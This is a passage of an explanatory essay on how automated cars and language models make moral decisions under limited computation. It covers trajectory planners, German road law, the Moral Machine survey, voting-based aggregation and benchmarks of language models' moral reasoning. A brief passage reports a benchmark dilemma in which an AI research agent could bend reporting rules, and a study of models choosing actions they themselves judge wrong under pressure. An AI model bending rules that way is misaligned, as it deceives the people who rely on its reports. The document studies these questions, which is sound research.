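This limit changed the results more than the choice between selfish and ethical weights did. Adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the planner with the survey weights reduced the total harm by 21 per cent, from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of 1 in 1,000,000 reduced it less, to 12.73, probably because braking is less useful when the traffic behind never reacts. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a companion paper, tries to derive one by comparing automated cars with other means of transport.

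### Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that combines a ranking with thresholds. In its Ethical Valence Theory, everyone on the road has a claim not to be harmed, and worse potential injuries make the claim stronger. Each person also has a valence, a rank that represents how strongly the public wants the car to protect someone like them. A moral profile then settles conflicts between the car's passengers and everyone else. The method is used only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule.

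The paper compares two profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A frontal collision counts as severe if it changes the car's speed by more than 7.78 metres a second, and for a pedestrian the limit is 6.94 metres a second.

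In the worked example, the car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's own passengers have the lowest.

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed of 54 kilometres an hour, each profile does the opposite of what its name suggests. Hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car stops protecting the pedestrian and chooses what is safest for its passengers. Hitting the pedestrian would also cause severe harm, so the egoistic car chooses what is safest for the pedestrian.

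The thresholds cause this reversal. If the car added up the paper's expected harm scores, with equal weights for everyone, it would hit the wall at both speeds. If impact severity rises evenly between the two cases, the altruistic car would switch from the wall to the pedestrian at about 33 kilometres an hour, so a difference of one kilometre an hour could change who gets hurt.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Their sample ranking uses people's ages, which conflicts with the German ethics rules for automated driving. The harm scores are rough because the car can't determine how a passenger is sitting or how strong another vehicle is. The method considers only the immediate collision, although avoiding one person may lead to a second dilemma. Valences can also create bad incentives. If cars were programmed to hit motorcyclists with helmets rather than those without,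 because they are more likely to survive, riders would have a reason not to wear one.

The theory's stated aim is to find out which behaviour people would accept, not to establish what is right. The profiles serve that aim reasonably well, because anyone can see from the example what a profile leads to and reject it. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) later combined the valences with several alternative decision rules in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, again to test how acceptable the results would be.

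### How much of the computing is ethics?

Running the Munich planner on all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel threads and a graphics processor, according to the project's code page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Each scenario therefore takes more than 14 minutes of thread time. Geisslinger puts the number of planned trajectories at around a million. If each belongs to one round of planning, a round takes about 1.7 seconds of thread time, while a car that plans ten times a second has 0.1 seconds for each round. But the total includes running the simulation and saving up to 200 gigabytes of records, and research code is rarely as fast as the software in a production car.

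The total combines ethics and prediction, but a rough count can separate them. Suppose the planner compares 100 trajectories, each with 20 moments, in a scene with ten other road users. It must estimate 20,000 collision probabilities, each of which requires adding up a predicted distribution over the area of the car, and it needs harm scores for these collisions. The planner applies the ethical principles only afterwards, when each trajectory has a short list of risks. Averaging the risks, comparing every pair and finding the greatest harm takes fewer than 1,000 simple operations per trajectory. For all 100 trajectories, the modest processor from the pallet example would need at most a tenth of a millisecond, or a thousandth of the time available.

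A planner that considers only its own passengers needs the same collision probabilities, so fairness to other people adds very little computation. The harm scores are less clear-cut, because they depend on both physics and a moral judgement about what counts as harm.

The simplifications that Geisslinger made to save time support this estimate. He approximated the collision calculations, kept the harm formula simple and left out how drivers respond to each other's responses. These all simplify the description of the physical situation, and he didn't drop any principle because it took too long to compute. He considered several other principles, including altruism and random choice, but left them out for reasons unrelated to computing time. Lack of time did rule out asking for everyone's consent to each decision, because the planner makes ten decisions a second.

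Later work has mostly changed how the car makes predictions or how it chooses. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the Munich planner's cost model and uses a different prediction network. *Learning to Drive Ethically* trains a driving program by trial and error, using a cost that combines collision probability and harm. Much of the weighing then happens during training, which makes it harder to see which weights the finished program follows. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) mainly evaluates trajectories by how well they fit human reasons.

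### The best trajectory in the sample

The Munich planner compares every valid trajectory in its sample, so it always finds the best-scoring one there. A better trajectory may exist outside the sample. If the sampled positions are a metre apart, for example, the safest position between a lorry and a cyclist may fall between two of them. Because nothing guarantees how close the planner's choice is to the best possible trajectory, its method is neither an exact solution to the problem of finding the best action nor an approximate one in the strict sense.

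Denser sampling would help with this, and the extra computation would be manageable. Doubling both the number of positions and the number of speeds gives four times as many trajectories. Denser sampling wouldn't help if the best manoeuvre has a different shape, such as swerving round an obstacle and back within two seconds, because the sample contains only single smooth shifts to one side. The car can begin to steer back when it plans again a tenth of a second later, but it can't take this into account when it decides whether to swerve.

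The planner also ignores anything that happens after two seconds. With a horizon of only one second, it couldn't properly assess the danger of overtaking and could end up in unforeseen situations. Geisslinger found that horizons longer than two seconds took more computation without significantly improving the results. He was choosing a program by how well it performs in the time available, as bounded optimality recommends. However, he could compare the horizons only in traffic that never reacted to the car.

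## German law: limiting which features may count

German law bars driverless cars from weighing lives by characteristics such as age and gender, which the Munich planner also ignores. The four-step argument also supports limiting the moral features a machine may weigh, but the law's drafters gave reasons that have little to do with computing time.

### From twenty rules to a law

In 2016, Germany's transport minister asked 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the group, which included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from two carmakers. The group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), published 20 rules. Its first priority was for cars to drive defensively enough to avoid dilemmas, but it also wrote rules for unavoidable accidents.

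In 2021, parliament added rules on driverless cars to the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). Such cars must have an accident-avoidance system, and the table compares the requirements for that system with the Commission's rules.

| Question | Ethics Commission | Road Traffic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People or property? | Accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people | Consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority |
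| Age, gender, physical or mental constitution? | No distinctions at all | No weighting by personal characteristics when human lives are at risk |
| One victim or several? | No offsetting of victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Only a general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| People who did not create the risk? | Those who did must not sacrifice them | No specific rule |

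Parliament last amended the Act in May 2026, but these requirements still have the wording of the government's 2021 draft. The manufacturer has to assess the car's risks and make a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements. The Act now also accepts cars with a European type approval under a 2022 EU regulation.

The Act also reduces the number of difficult decisions a car will face. A driverless car may operate only in approved areas. According to the government's explanation of the bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), these areas might have to exclude railway crossings without barriers, which is where Lamport imagined his hesitating driver. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop somewhere safe and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor,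 who then has much more time to decide whether to allow it. According to the explanation, this procedure doesn't cover sudden problems such as the pallet, which the car must handle by itself.

### Fewer victims without trading lives

The Commission bans offsetting victims but permits reducing the number of injuries. It argues that these rules are consistent because engineers write the software before anyone knows who will be in an accident. A program that keeps the number of victims low can be in everyone's interest, provided it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

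Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and is equally likely to be heading for either. Each of the six people is equally likely to be the one alone. A car that never swerves kills three people on average, so each person has a 50 per cent chance of dying. If the car always steers towards the single person, the chance falls to about 17 per cent, so all six would prefer this program beforehand.

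But suppose one of the six is a cyclist who always rides alone, while the other five always travel together. The program then raises the cyclist's risk from 50 to 100 per cent. It saves as many lives as before but no longer meets the Commission's condition. Real road users are more like this second group, since some regularly travel alone and others regularly travel in buses. An engineer would therefore find it hard to show that any such program reduces everyone's risk equally.

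The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. Its members couldn't agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car can save, and they recommended further study.

### Dignity, not processor time

The explanation in the Deutscher Bundestag bill derives the constitutional limits on such decisions mainly from human dignity and from the right to life and physical integrity. It doesn't cite the constitution's separate article on equality. But the appeal to dignity implies equality, because if everyone has the same dignity, nobody's age can make their life count for more.

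The Ethics Commission also relied on a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. The Commission acknowledged that lawyers and ethicists dispute this position.

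These reasons don't depend on processor speed, and the ban would still apply if the car had perfect sensors and an hour to decide. The ban therefore supports the conclusion that a machine should limit which moral features it considers, but not the four-step argument for that conclusion. Someone who rejects the court's view of dignity has no reason left to accept the limit.

Technical feasibility did influence a different rule, the priority of people over property. The Commission noted that damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and other property damage could bring down a city's power grid. To minimise injuries, a car would have to predict who might be hurt by such damage. The Commission still chose the simple ranking because it was feasible and would work in most cases, and a better solution wasn't yet possible. This is the closest the German rules come to the four-step argument,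 although the obstacle was again the difficulty of prediction.

The government gave another practical reason for a general rule in its explanation, arguing that legislators can't regulate dilemmas one by one because any list would remain incomplete. The panel in the medical example had the same problem, because it could never have judged every profile of duties.

### Rules that limit manoeuvres or results

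Regulators can also restrict what a car may do instead of what it may consider. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a United Nations regulation, R157, for cars that keep their lane automatically but can ask a person to take over. Such a car may swerve to avoid a collision only under three conditions:

- swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and for other road users;
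- it doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path;
- it doesn't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

In the pallet example, steering onto the edge of the pavement would endanger a pedestrian who would be safe if the car braked. The manoeuvre therefore fails the first condition, and the car has to brake. It doesn't need to calculate how many injured passengers would outweigh an injured pedestrian, but it must still predict what would happen if it swerved.

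Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates results instead. Under the Act, the government must write safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A manufacturer can meet this kind of standard whether its cars weigh many features or very few.

### Forty million answers

A small group of experts and a parliament made the German rules. Awad and colleagues instead asked the public, through an online survey called the Moral Machine, published in 2018. Hölzer reports that the survey collected 40 million responses in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Participants saw a car about to kill people or animals and chose which of two outcomes they preferred.

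The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six were the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

Participants most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, many over few and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so roughly three in four answers favoured the young. The German rules also put humans before animals, but they forbid favouring the young.

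Preferences also differed between three clusters of countries: a Western one that included North America and many European countries, an Eastern one that included many countries in the Far East, and a Southern one that included Latin America and countries with French influence. Participants in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young. Too few people in Africa took part for an African cluster to emerge. Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would then have to program a different version of the car for each country.

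The survey also forced people to choose. Hölzer describes a much smaller study by Bigman and Gray, with fewer than 1,000 participants, that let people ask for equal treatment instead. The share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent, and 61.1 per cent preferred to treat young and old equally. Many people who choose the young when forced to may therefore only be breaking a tie, and may not want age programmed into cars. Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, later explained that the survey included social status to show why such experiments are a limited guide to policy.

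Researchers disagree about whether people want self-driving cars to save the greater number. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that when Bigman and Gray's participants could choose equal treatment, only 17.9 per cent did, while 81.6 per cent wanted to save more lives. They call this perhaps their book's most important finding. Hölzer argues from Bigman and Gray's supplementary data that the two figures are reversed. If he is right, the study supports the Commission's caution about numbers as well as its ban on counting age.

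Roff's objection to trolley cases also applies to the survey, which told participants exactly who would die. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. A participant who would choose to save someone known to be a child may not want the car to swerve when there is a 60 per cent chance that a small shape is a child.

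### An election held in advance

Collecting millions of judgements takes months, but a car can use them in a fraction of a second with the method in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). Noothigattu and colleagues first learn a model of each voter from that person's choices between pairs of outcomes, then combine the models into one. In an emergency, the car scores its options with the combined model and picks the highest-scoring one.

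With a million voters and 20 weights in each voter's model, the modest processor from the pallet example would take about four seconds to score 100 trajectories with every model separately. Scoring them with the combined model takes four millionths of a second, however many people voted.

The shortcut is legitimate only if the combined model picks the option that the voters would have elected. To prove this, the researchers defined a relation called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In this example, 100 voters rank three manoeuvres:

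| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 20 |
| A, C, B | 15 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 15 | C, B, A | 10 |

A swap-dominates B because the number on the left is larger in every row. Most of the common voting rules will then rank A above B. If only first places count, A wins with 45 votes to B's 30 and C's 25. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, A wins with 125 points to B's 100 and C's 75.

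Noothigattu and colleagues proved that under two standard statistical models of choice, an option with a higher typical score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. One of these models extends the Bradley–Terry model, used in the kidney survey, to rankings of more than two options. The car can therefore choose the option with the highest score without holding an election, and the designers don't have to decide between the many voting rules that would give the same result. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) confirms that many well-known voting rules select the most dominating options, though this depends on how the designers learn the voters' preferences.

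The voting rules agree because the statistical models treat people's rankings as random variation around one set of scores. A divided public may not fit those models. Suppose 40 voters rank the manoeuvres A, B, C, another 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. A wins if only first places count. But if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins with 125 points to A's 80, and 60 of the 100 voters prefer B to A. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other, so the choice of voting rule determines who gets hurt. A combined model would hide this disagreement because it would still produce a single highest score.

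The system also needs protection against manipulation. *Classes of Aggregation Rules* leaves it to future work to find rules under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences or voting several times. For example, a carmaker might want to flood an online survey with answers that favor protecting passengers.

The system does most of the weighing before the emergency, like the saved rules in Stenseke and Balkenius's simulation, and so weakens the argument from time limits in the same way. But a German manufacturer that trained such a system on the Moral Machine answers would have to remove age, gender, fitness and social status, no matter how many voters wanted them counted or how quickly they could be computed.

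### The case for counting age

Age is harder to exclude than gender if people judge a program before anyone knows who will be in an accident. A program that spares a 20-year-old with 60 years left to live instead of a 70-year-old with 15 would favour nearly everyone when they are young and disadvantage them when they are old. Over a lifetime, people could expect to gain years from it. The vaccination argument that the Commission applied to the number of people harmed therefore seems to apply to age too. It doesn't apply to gender or lifelong disability, because most people stay in the same group all their lives.

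A defender of the ban can reply that people who are 70 when the program starts would have its disadvantages without having had its benefits. A more fundamental reply, based on dignity, is that the 70-year-old's life has the same standing as anyone else's, whatever she might have agreed to at 20.

Age could also count for two reasons that can conflict: older people are frailer, and younger people have more years of life to lose. Suppose a collision would kill a 20-year-old with a probability of 20 per cent and a 70-year-old with a probability of 40 per cent. A car that minimises expected deaths should hit the 20-year-old. A car that minimises lost years of life should hit the 70-year-old, because the expected loss is 6 years instead of 12. Anyone who wants age to count must therefore first decide which of these reasons matters.

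The frailty example also shows a tension in German law. A car that accounts for frailty can predict harm more accurately, which should help it reduce harm as the Bundesministerium der Justiz text requires. But sparing the older person for this reason means treating people differently because of their physical constitution. A manufacturer might argue that it uses age only to predict injuries, not to weigh lives. That argument is weaker under the Commission's rule, which prohibits any distinction, than under the Act, which prohibits weighting.

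Excluding a feature from the decision doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small people such as children less easily, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A car that ignores age in its decisions could therefore still hit children more often than adults. Engineers will notice this only if they label their test data by characteristics such as body size and skin tone and compare the results, so manufacturers may have to record personal features during testing even if the car doesn't use them in its decisions.

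### Who should decide?

Paulo and Kirchmair want public preferences to influence the regulation of automated cars, but they argue that neither philosophers' theories nor majority opinion is enough alone. They say theories of justice are supposed to guide action, so they must be accessible to the people who will act on them. They think philosophers should help the public deliberate by clarifying principles and criticising arguments.

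Paulo and Kirchmair adapt a method by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, under which a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. Preferences count only after researchers have filtered out distortions, for example by offering an equal-treatment option. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker. Both the surveys and the theories conflict on age. Kantian ethics rules out distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian would favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. The right to equal treatment breaks the tie, so the car should ignore age, which is the same ban that German law imposes.

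Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate, largely welcomes this approach. He objects that Paulo and Kirchmair don't explain how to balance preferences against theories. He also notes that human rights can rule out some policies without identifying a single right one, and that they may only repeat what the moral theories have already established.

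Hölzer's main complaint is that the book has no engineer's perspective. Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases as a way to isolate a moral question, and set aside the probability that an object is a person or that a crash will kill. Hölzer replies that a regulator can't set these probabilities aside, because a swerving car may meet other road users it hasn't detected, or lose control if it leaves the road. He concludes that a car should brake by default until it can predict well enough what would happen if it swerved.

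In the pallet example, braking by default is enough to avoid a collision. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes as hard as the Volvo in the Tempe tests needs about 11 metres to stop. Even if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, it stops after about 15 metres, five metres short of the pallet. The dilemma between passenger and pedestrian arises only if the software spends most of its one second choosing between them.

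On a wet road or at a higher speed, the car would brake and still hit whatever is in front of it, even if the next lane were empty. Braking by default also protects people beside the car more than those ahead of it, which is a moral priority even though the car weighs almost no moral considerations when it brakes. A designer who allows exceptions has to decide how probable it must be that the next lane is clear before the car may swerve. If that threshold is very high, the car will sometimes hit a person it could have avoided.

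## Language models: does more reasoning give better moral decisions?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike a car that brakes by default or the Munich planner, which gives average risk a weight of 0.53, it contains no explicit rule that anyone can read or weight that anyone can change. Its moral priorities are implicit in up to hundreds of billions of parameters. Training adjusts these parameters first to predict text and then to produce better answers.

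Language models also make it easy to vary the amount of computation. A model does more computing when it writes out its reasoning before answering, and many models have a setting for this. Researchers can therefore test an assumption of the four-step argument, that a machine with less time to weigh considerations makes worse moral decisions.

### Inferring weights from answers

Researchers can estimate a language model's priorities by changing one feature of a dilemma at a time and seeing how often the answer changes. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) did this for nine features, using up to 10,000 driving dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine survey. If a model spares a group in 70 per cent of scenarios when its members are young and in 40 per cent when they are old, the model's implicit weight for age is 30 percentage points.

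*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested strongly rejected harming one person to help others and strongly endorsed caring about everyone's welfare equally. This combination matched neither the views of a sample of ordinary people nor any particular moral theory.

The results also depend on how the researcher asks the question. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this with 20 dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Most of this was a bias towards the word "no", and the rest was towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of bias on the same test, but a more detailed test found a bias of 0.42 towards whichever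 answer affirmed the proposition, regardless of its label or position.

Huang got more consistent results by letting the models answer in their own words and having a second model classify the answers. A designer who asked a language model to pick "brake" or "swerve" from a list would need to check that reversing the list didn't change the choice.

### Breadth, depth and a fixed budget

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, a 2026 workshop paper, offer a theory of why more computation should help. They describe a moral situation as a network of people or other entities, with links between those that affect each other. Breadth, *b*, is the number of entities plus the number of links that an agent represents separately. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps for which the agent follows the consequences. The simplest version of their cost formula is

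Cost = *αb* + *βbH<sup>p</sup>*,

where *α* and *β* are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation, and the second is the cost of simulating what happens next. With a fixed budget, an agent that represents more can't look as far ahead. Moral regret is the value of the best possible action minus the value of the action the agent chooses.

The example is an online network of five accounts. Two belong to extremists, one to a "connector" who passes on their views, and two to moderates. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly, though fastest from the connector. The table shows the value of each option, and figures closer to zero are better.

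| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that considers only two steps sanctions all three accounts, with a regret of about 0.32. Running the paper's equations one step at a time shows that sanctioning only the extremists becomes the better option at seven steps.

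Now suppose that *α*, *β* and *p* are all 1, so the cost is *b*(1 + *H*), and that the budget is 60. The moderator could represent the network in three ways:

- **All five accounts separately.** With six links, the breadth is 11. The budget allows four steps, so the program wrongly sanctions the connector.
- **The extremists as one unit and the moderates as another.** With the connector, that makes three units and two links, for a breadth of 5. The budget allows 11 steps, and the program makes the right choice.
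- **The extremists and the connector as one unit, the moderates as another.** The breadth is 3 and the budget allows 19 steps, but the program must now treat the connector like the extremists. It sanctions all three again.

The second version works because it merges only accounts in identical positions. Everyone's interests still count, so the program saves computation without dropping a moral feature. But somebody has to find out which accounts are safe to merge, and the formula doesn't include that work.

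Kanwal and colleagues assume that the moral objective is fixed, that the agent knows how the situation will develop, and that it always finds the best action available in its simplified version of the situation. The second assumption did not hold for the software in Tempe. The third removes most of the difficulty that Stenseke studied, because the formula leaves out the computation needed to compare plans.

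Getting the objective right matters just as much. In the example, each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. If each step counted for only half as much, sanctioning all three accounts would be the better choice however far ahead the program looked. More computation wouldn't show which discount is right.

The paper also describes moral theories as different ways of using a budget. Utilitarianism uses it for breadth, to include as many people as possible. Contractualism, which asks whether an action can be justified to each person affected, uses it for depth. Virtue ethics has a depth of zero, because the agent acts on dispositions it learned earlier. A language model that answers without reasoning is similar, since it relies mostly on what it learned during training.

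Kanwal and colleagues apply this to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on acceptable values. They argue that human moral judgements reflect the limits of human brains, so a system that imitates those judgements may inherit the limits. They think designers should instead build systems whose moral reasoning expands as their computing capacity grows. The paper doesn't test this on a language model. A direct test would need a moral objective that everyone accepted, so that researchers could measure regret. Other studies have had to use substitutes, such as agreement with the public, with other models or with experts.

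### Closer to human answers

Takemoto judged each model by how closely it matched the public, calculating the distance between its nine weights and those of the survey's participants. A model that differed from people by 10 percentage points on every feature would be at a distance of 0.3. The study covered 75 versions of language models, with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters.

Larger models made decisions closer to people's, but ten times as many parameters reduced the distance by only about 21 per cent. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially small ones. If Takemoto's formula measures size in billions of parameters, reasoning reduced the distance by about 31 per cent for a model with one billion parameters and 10 per cent for a model with 100 billion.

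These results don't support the claim by Kanwal and colleagues, because models score better on Takemoto's measure through the imitation that Kanwal and colleagues warn against. To reach a distance of zero, a model would have to favour the young and people of high status as strongly as the survey's participants did, and German law forbids weighting lives by such features. Nearly all the models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the sizes of the commercial ones are estimates.

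*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), an earlier comparison of 14 models on 27 dilemmas, reports that reasoning made the models more decisive and their justifications more coherent, but could also move their choices further from human norms. Whether reasoning brings a model closer to people may therefore depend on the dilemmas and on which people the researchers use for comparison.

### Agreement between models

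In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) wrote 100 scenarios and put each to the same versions of five models three times with reasoning and three times without. This comparison needed no human answers. Reasoning changed the majority verdict in only 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios. It more often changed the moral theory that the model named as its reason, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

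Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and were divided on the other 21. Five models form ten pairs, and an average of 5.4 pairs agreed in the disputed scenarios. With reasoning, that average rose to 6.7, but the models no longer all agreed on four of the 79 scenarios. Chance could explain part of both changes. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning, so random variation between the two rounds would tend to raise agreement there and lower it in the rest. Madur also warns that the improvement wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

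The clearest benefit of reasoning was that models treated different people more consistently. Each of ten dilemmas had three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without reasoning and on one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved from two to one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at one. This is useful to anyone who wants a machine to ignore such details, but the net improvement across the five models was only four dilemmas.

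Huang found that reasoning reduced some biases and left others. It removed most of Sonnet 4.5's large bias. Maximum reasoning nearly eliminated Sonnet 4.6's bias towards one position on the page, but not its bias towards a particular word. It shifted the moral stance of Claude Opus 5, a newer model, by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, but made its answers to differently worded questions more consistent.

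### Covering the considerations

A test can also grade the reasoning itself. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, about 23 for each. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The criteria include considerations that good reasoning should mention, trade-offs it should explain and harmful advice it should avoid. A language model then checks whether another model's reasoning meets each criterion.

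The test measures how thorough the reasoning is and doesn't require a particular decision. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. A high score is therefore not evidence that the resulting choice is right.

The 14 models met 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm, but only 53 per cent of those on identifying relevant considerations and 48 per cent of those on weighing them logically. (The last figure is the average of the paper's scores for individual models; its text gives 41.5 per cent.) In the terms of *Bounded Morality*, the models fell short in both breadth and depth. However, developers have since replaced GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the models tested.

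Larger models didn't do better overall. In each of the five families tested, a medium or small model had the highest score. The researchers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down, which gives them fewer chances to meet a criterion.

They also calculated a length-corrected score by multiplying the original score by 1,000 and dividing by the average number of characters in the reasoning. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters gets 20, while one that scores 45 with 1,000 characters stays at 45. On this measure, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The correction is meant to reward efficiency, since people often have limited time for moral decisions too. But it halves the value of a consideration when the text is twice as long, even though a shorter text has no advantage in a car with ten seconds to decide if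 both finish in time.

Comparisons between model families are less reliable. Developers of open models publish the full reasoning, but developers of commercial models tend to provide only generated summaries, which may omit considerations the model used.

A model may also write down a consideration without using it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models gave nearly identical kinds of explanation for six very different dilemmas. Some justified their choices with sophisticated principles that didn't fit those choices. Longer reasoning can therefore look more thorough without making the decision better.

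### Acting on a judgement

A language model may judge an action wrong when asked about it, yet still choose it under pressure. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether reasoning narrows this gap. Two of the models tested had the gap, and in both, reasoning about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to their own judgements.

One of the models was OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model. The researchers allowed it 512 tokens of reasoning, but it finished within that limit only 8 per cent of the time, so they usually cut it off and forced a decision. The unfinished reasoning still lowered the probability of the wrong choice by about 8 percentage points. An equally long task with no moral content, cut off in the same way, raised that probability by about 3 points. Just stating the relevant norm had about a third of the effect of reasoning. In one model, just 64 tokens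 of reasoning lowered the probability by about 20 points.

This is the most direct evidence here on time pressure. It suggests that moral reasoning in a language model can work somewhat like an anytime algorithm, in that an interrupted attempt is still better than none. It also suggests that a designer can save computation by writing the norm into the instructions in advance. But the study measures success by the model's own judgement, and if that judgement is bad, reasoning makes the model act on it more reliably.

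### Details that shouldn't matter

A machine with better sensors picks up more irrelevant information as well as more morally relevant information. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant information in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by placing short, unrelated stories before moral choices. For example, a story about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic might come before a choice about whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters, over 30 percentage points less likely to make the obviously right choice.

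Most of that drop seems to come from the extra text rather than its mood, because unpleasant stories lowered the figure by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones did. Three of the four main models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and GPT-4.1, the largest, was generally less affected. Shaw and colleagues also limited each answer in this part of the study to three tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. The result shows that extra text can easily distract a small, fast model, but it does not show whether reasoning would help.

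Other changes have smaller effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewritten versions of 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. Small changes in wording reversed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models saw the same text again (4 to 13 per cent). Changing the story's point of view reversed 24.3 per cent, mostly in ambiguous cases. The kidney survey participants' answers were also least stable when the decision was close.

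The models may be better at noticing moral features than at weighing them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Irrelevant changes often altered the number of features a model listed, but hardly changed the list's content. The two studies used different cases, so they can't establish this difference by themselves. If the difference is real, a designer could use a language model to list the features and a written weighting function to combine them.

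### Could a language model decide in time?

Madur's study recorded how many tokens each model used for reasoning, but not how long each answer took. The next table converts the average token counts into time, assuming the system generates 100 tokens a second, and into the distance a car covers in that time at 50 kilometres an hour.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed by reasoning | Time | Distance |
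| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 0.3 s | 5 m |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 0.8 s | 12 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 5.3 s | 74 m |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 9.1 s | 127 m |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 26 s | 367 m |

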